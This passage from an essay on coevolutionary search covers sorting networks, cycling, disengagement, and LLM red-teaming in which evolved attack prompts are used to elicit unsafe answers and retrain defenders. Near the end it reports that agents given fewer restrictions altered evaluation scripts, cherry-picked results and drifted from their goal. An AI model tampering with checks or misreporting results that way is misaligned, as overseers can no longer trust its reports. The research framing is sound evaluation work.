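A fixed set of tests has the same gaps for the whole run, and random tests tend to miss rare faults. Coevolution is meant to address both problems by evolving the tests as well. Candidates score well by passing tests, and tests score well when candidates fail them.

### Hillis's sorting networks

The idea goes back to *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (Hillis, 1990). A sorting network sorts numbers with a fixed list of steps such as "compare the numbers in positions 3 and 7, and swap them if they are in the wrong order". Networks that need fewer comparisons are better. The best known network for 16 numbers had 65 comparisons in 1962 and 63 in 1964, and each time people thought that was the minimum. By 1969 the record was 60, and it still stood when Hillis wrote.

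Hillis placed 65,536 networks on a grid, where each bred with a near neighbour. He scored each network by the share of a random sample of inputs it sorted correctly, and only the better half had offspring. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparisons. The population tended to settle on a decent network that could improve only by first getting worse. The tests had also become too easy, since nearly every network passed nearly all of them.

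He then put a second population on the same grid. Each member was a group of 10 to 20 inputs, and its score was how many of those inputs the network at the same spot failed to sort. These runs gave better results faster, and the best network had 61 comparisons, one more than the record.

Suppose a network fails on one input in 1,000. A test made up of 20 random inputs exposes the fault only about 2 per cent of the time. But a test that exposes it scores well and has offspring, so the same input soon appears in neighbouring tests. If the faulty network spreads across the grid, tests that defeat it also score well in more places.

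Hillis doesn't say how many runs he made. He also tried two simpler methods, changing the tests over time and varying them across the grid, but gives no results for either. The drop from 65 to 61 therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from evolving the tests rather than merely changing them. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, criticises the paper for its lack of proper measurements. Every network also started with 32 comparisons that most of the best known networks share, which helped the search.

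The network is easier to trust than the comparison because anyone can check it completely. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any input, so 65,536 tests are enough to check a network with 16 inputs.

However, evolving the inputs doesn't fix a bad checker. The GenProg repair that always returned an empty list would have passed on any inputs that evolution produced. Hillis's networks couldn't have passed this way because they can only swap numbers.

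### Cycling

In rock-paper-scissors, no move beats both of the others. Suppose the candidates mostly play rock and their opponents mostly play scissors. Opponents that play paper now do best and take over. Candidates that play scissors take over next, followed by opponents that play rock, candidates that play paper, opponents that play scissors and finally candidates that play rock. After these six takeovers both populations are back where they started, although each takeover was an improvement against the other population at the time.

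Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, call this pattern intransitive superiority and note that it is often hard to know whether a problem contains it. A coding agent could go through a similar cycle if it gained a check for one type of bug, lost it once the tests moved on to another type, and then needed it again. Casas describes an experiment in which Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved controllers for predator and prey robots. Nolfi and Floreano concluded that such populations can cycle between strategies that bring only a temporary advantage.

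Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed keeping the best opponent of every generation in a "hall of fame" and testing candidates against both this archive and the current opponents. If the archive holds rock, paper and scissors in equal numbers, a candidate that switches from rock to scissors gains nothing against it, so the overall reward for adapting to the current opponents is smaller. Nolfi and Floreano warned that a growing archive shifts selection towards beating past opponents. If each candidate plays 25 current opponents and every member of the hall of fame, the current opponents account for less than 5 per cent of its games after 500 generations.

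Two of Rosin and Belew's other ideas make better use of the games. The first saves computing time by having candidates play only a sample of opponents. The sample starts with the opponent that won most often in the last generation and adds others that beat whatever it lost to. The second, competitive fitness sharing, makes each opponent worth one point, divided among all the candidates that beat it. A candidate that beats ten opponents, each also beaten by 19 others, gets half a point, while one that beats a single opponent nobody else can beat gets a full point. Rosin and Belew tested their methods on Nim and three-dimensional noughts and crosses, and Casas considers their evaluation the most careful of the early work.

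Sharing has its own weakness, because it can leave a designer without a single good candidate. In *Caring versus Sharing*, Cartlidge and Bullock made up a game with two halves, in which ordinary coevolution cycled between candidates suited to one half and candidates suited to the other. Sharing points stopped the cycle, but the candidates split into two lasting groups of specialists. Together they won about half of their games, but each candidate on its own was still extremely vulnerable to opponents from the other half.

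### When one side always wins

Coevolution also stalls if one population gets too far ahead, which researchers call disengagement. In a game where the string with more ones wins, for example, the candidates might have between 45 and 60 ones while every opponent has at least 70. All the candidates then score zero, so selection picks parents at random, and the candidate with 60 ones is no more likely to be picked than the one with 45. Mutation then moves the strings back towards half ones.

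Cartlidge and Bullock ran this game with two populations of 25 strings, each 100 bits long, and gave the opponents an advantage by making their mutations produce ones three times out of four. In a typical run, the populations disengaged twice, the second time for about 250 generations, and both got worse while disengaged. Many real problems have a similar imbalance. For example, at the start of a run, a list that is hard to sort is much easier to find than a network that can sort it. If tests can be impossible, the imbalance is permanent, because no candidate can ever pass an impossible test.

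Their remedy comes from biology, where a parasite that disables its host too quickly may not get the chance to spread. They reduce the reward for opponents that win too often. Let $x$ be an opponent's number of wins divided by that of the most successful opponent in its generation. Its fitness is

$$f(x,\lambda) = \frac{2x}{\lambda} - \frac{x^2}{\lambda^2},$$

which is highest at $x = \lambda$. The designer sets $\lambda$, the "virulence", between 0.5 and 1:

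| Wins relative to the best opponent | Fitness at $\lambda = 1$ | Fitness at $\lambda = 0.75$ | Fitness at $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

At $\lambda = 0.75$, an opponent that sometimes loses gets a higher fitness than one that never loses, and its losses let selection distinguish stronger candidates from weaker ones. Cartlidge and Bullock repeated their typical run with the same random numbers but switched to $\lambda = 0.75$ at generation 250, and the second disengagement did not happen. In the game with two halves, $\lambda = 0.5$ produced candidates that could handle both. The formula can't re-engage populations that have already disengaged, because if every opponent wins every game, they all have $x = 1$ and therefore the same fitness, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

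The evidence from a practical problem is weaker. In *Learning lessons from the common cold*, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved sorting networks for 13 numbers with an earlier version of the method. They did 30 runs for each setting and checked the results against every possible input of zeros and ones. Reduced virulence clearly helped with populations of 25, but the benefit shrank at 50 and again at 100. This is consistent with disengagement being the cause, since a large population is less likely to lose every game. Cartlidge and Bullock call the results suggestive but not conclusive. With populations close to the size of Hillis's, the method might make no difference.

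Weak opponents also produce weak candidates, so a low $\lambda$ can leave the search stuck at a mediocre level. The best value of $\lambda$ changes during a run, and Cartlidge and Bullock had no automatic way to adjust it. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) introduced such a method and reported that it was more efficient than a fixed setting on sorting networks and mazes.

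### Progress against whom?

A win rate is also a poor measure of how good a candidate is. Two populations with 30 ones per string win about half of their games against each other, and so do two populations with 90. The rate can rise while the candidates get worse. Candidates with 60 ones win about half of their games against opponents with 60, but if the candidates fall to 55 and the opponents to 50, the candidates win every game. Watson and Pollack therefore distinguish a player's perceived performance from its performance on an external measure.

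For number strings, the external measure is simply the number of ones. Nolfi and Floreano had no such count for their robots, so they played the best robot of each generation against the best opponents of all generations. This "master tournament" shows whether later robots beat earlier ones, but it contains only strategies that evolved in the same run. Jason Noble and Richard Watson added some fixed strategies of their own to the opponents that their evolving poker players faced. These strategies were not very strong, but a rising score against them could not be due to the opponents getting worse.

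Outside opponents can also improve the search. In experiments on Othello, players evolved against random strategies did better in general than players from ordinary coevolution, and adding random strategies to a two-population set-up eliminated the difference. But other researchers found that in Go, coevolved networks did better than networks evolved against one fixed program, because a fixed program limits what its opponents can learn. A mixture of evolving and outside opponents seems safer when nobody knows which kind of game a problem resembles.

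### Attacks and defences that evolve together

Training an AI model on attacks that evolution has found is a simple form of coevolution, in which the model acts as the candidates. Rainbow Teaming (2024), for example, evolved prompts that made language models give unsafe answers. One language model wrote variations of the prompts and another judged the results, while quality-diversity search kept the most effective prompt for each combination of risk and style of attack. The developers then trained a model on the prompts paired with safe answers, and reported that it became considerably safer without becoming less capable.

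The strength of such a result depends on where the unseen attacks came from. Prompts held out from the same search resemble those in the training data, so a model can learn to refuse them by recognising their style. A harder test is to start a new search against the retrained model. Nguyen and colleagues retrained digit classifiers on fooling images for 15 rounds, and new searches still fooled them after every round, so a few rounds of training on old attacks don't necessarily make new ones harder to find.

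Dong and colleagues describe newer systems in which attackers and defenders both change continually. In one, attackers evolve against a team of agents whose policies are also changing. In another, attack prompts evolve while reinforcement learning updates the defending model. Some systems also store what each side has learned. A newly found attack leads to a change in the guardrail, the filter around the model, and that change affects which attacks still work in the next round.

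The survey starts from a standard way of stating the defender's problem. If $L(a,d)$ is the harm that attack $a$ does to defence $d$, and $A$ contains all possible attacks, the defender is looking for

$$\min_{d}\,\max_{a \in A} L(a,d),$$

the defence whose worst case is least bad. A coevolving system can only measure the worst case among the attacks it currently holds. Once an old attack has stopped working and dropped out, nothing in the score penalises a defence that becomes vulnerable to it again, and the two sides can start to cycle. Keeping the old attacks in an archive deals with that problem, but not with attacks that neither side has ever produced.

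The defender's score also needs to include its responses to ordinary requests, because a model that refuses everything defeats every attack. All attacks then score zero, the populations disengage, and the resulting model is useless. Dong and colleagues list helpfulness versus harmlessness among the trade-offs that call for several objectives.

Finally, if a language model judges whether attacks worked and has a blind spot, attacks can evolve to be wrongly counted as successes. Training on them makes the defender refuse harmless text, though both sides may appear to be improving. People can check for this by labelling a sample of the verdicts themselves. To find out whether the defence is keeping up, they can give a fresh attacker the same budget against each version of the model. They can include ordinary requests in the test so that refusing everything doesn't count as success.

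### Evolving the evaluator

Some recent systems evolve the scoring rule itself. In *MEMENTO*, Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues (2026) used language models to write control programs for robots, including a simulated arm that had to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The puzzle takes many moves. If programs are scored only on whether they solve it, one that fails at the second move gets the same score as one that fails at the last, which provides too little information to guide the search.

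MEMENTO first evolves an evaluator that gives partial credit and detailed feedback. The system runs a starting program several times and records what happens. A language model writes a pool of evaluators, each of which scores the same recordings. A language model then judges the evaluators repeatedly, and the best is chosen by majority vote. The system writes variations on the winner and holds another vote, repeating this for a set number of rounds. It then freezes the evaluator before evolving the control programs.

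Freezing the evaluator rules out cycling and disengagement, but the evaluator is chosen on weak evidence. All the evaluators see recordings of one program, so nothing tests whether an evaluator would rank a good program above one that exploits it. If each of five judges is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote is right 84 per cent of the time, but if they all make the same errors, the vote is no more accurate than a single judge.

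To check the outcome, however, the system records how often each control program actually completes the task and does not use that figure in the search. Sygkounas and colleagues report that, by this measure, MEMENTO did better than two earlier evolutionary methods adapted to the same tasks, including on arrangements of objects and rooms that the search had not used. When the evaluators did not evolve, the search solved neither of its two kinds of task. The team also ran the best Tower of Hanoi program on a physical robot arm, where a program that merely exploited the simulator would probably have failed.

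### Evolving the objective

Zhang and colleagues, whose search for 3-SAT programs came up in the second section, kept changing the objective while the search ran. A language model wrote 42 scoring rules over time, and each ranked all the programs. The system combined the rankings by a weighted vote, in which rule $i$ had a weight proportional to

$$\max(\tilde\tau_i,\,0)\times 0.9^{\,\text{age}_i}.$$

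Here $\tilde\tau_i$ is the rule's median agreement with the other rules, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the rule's age is the number of rounds between its creation and that of the newest rule. A rule that disagrees with most of the others therefore gets zero weight, and old rules gradually lose influence. This vote moved design 247, whose high score depended on extrapolation, far down the ranking.

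Rules can agree with one another and still be wrong. Suppose three rules share a flaw and agree perfectly, two sound rules also agree perfectly, and there is no agreement between the two groups. Each flawed rule has agreement scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 with the other four, for a median of 0.5. Each sound rule has scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, for a median of zero, so the flawed rules get all the weight. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this danger of an echo chamber and had another agent review the weights. But that agent ran on the same language model as the agent that wrote the rules, so it could easily share the rules' flaws.

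To compare objectives, they used the largest problem size at which a program solved more than half of 100 problems within a fixed budget. All runs started from a program that managed 453 variables. The search reached 1,280 variables with evolving objectives, or 905 without the reviewing agent. With a fixed objective supplied by an expert, it reached 2,560 in one run and 640 in another. The average of those two runs is also 1,280 on a logarithmic scale, which suits sizes that grow by a constant factor. On this evidence, evolving the objective was no better than keeping a good one fixed, and there were too few runs to tell whether it was more reliable.

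This measure isn't fully independent of the evolving objectives either, since many of the later rules also rewarded solving large problems. New problems provide a cleaner check. On those with 2,560 variables, the best program from the evolving objectives needed a median of about 655,000 steps, and the best from the fixed objective needed about 497,000, with overlapping margins of error. The original program, tuned separately, solved fewer than half of the problems within 25 million steps. Both searches had therefore found real improvements, and anyone can check a 3-SAT solution against the problem.

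Zhang and colleagues let the agents change the scoring rules but limited what else they could change. In preliminary experiments with fewer restrictions, the agents altered the evaluation scripts, picked out favourable results and drifted from the original goal.
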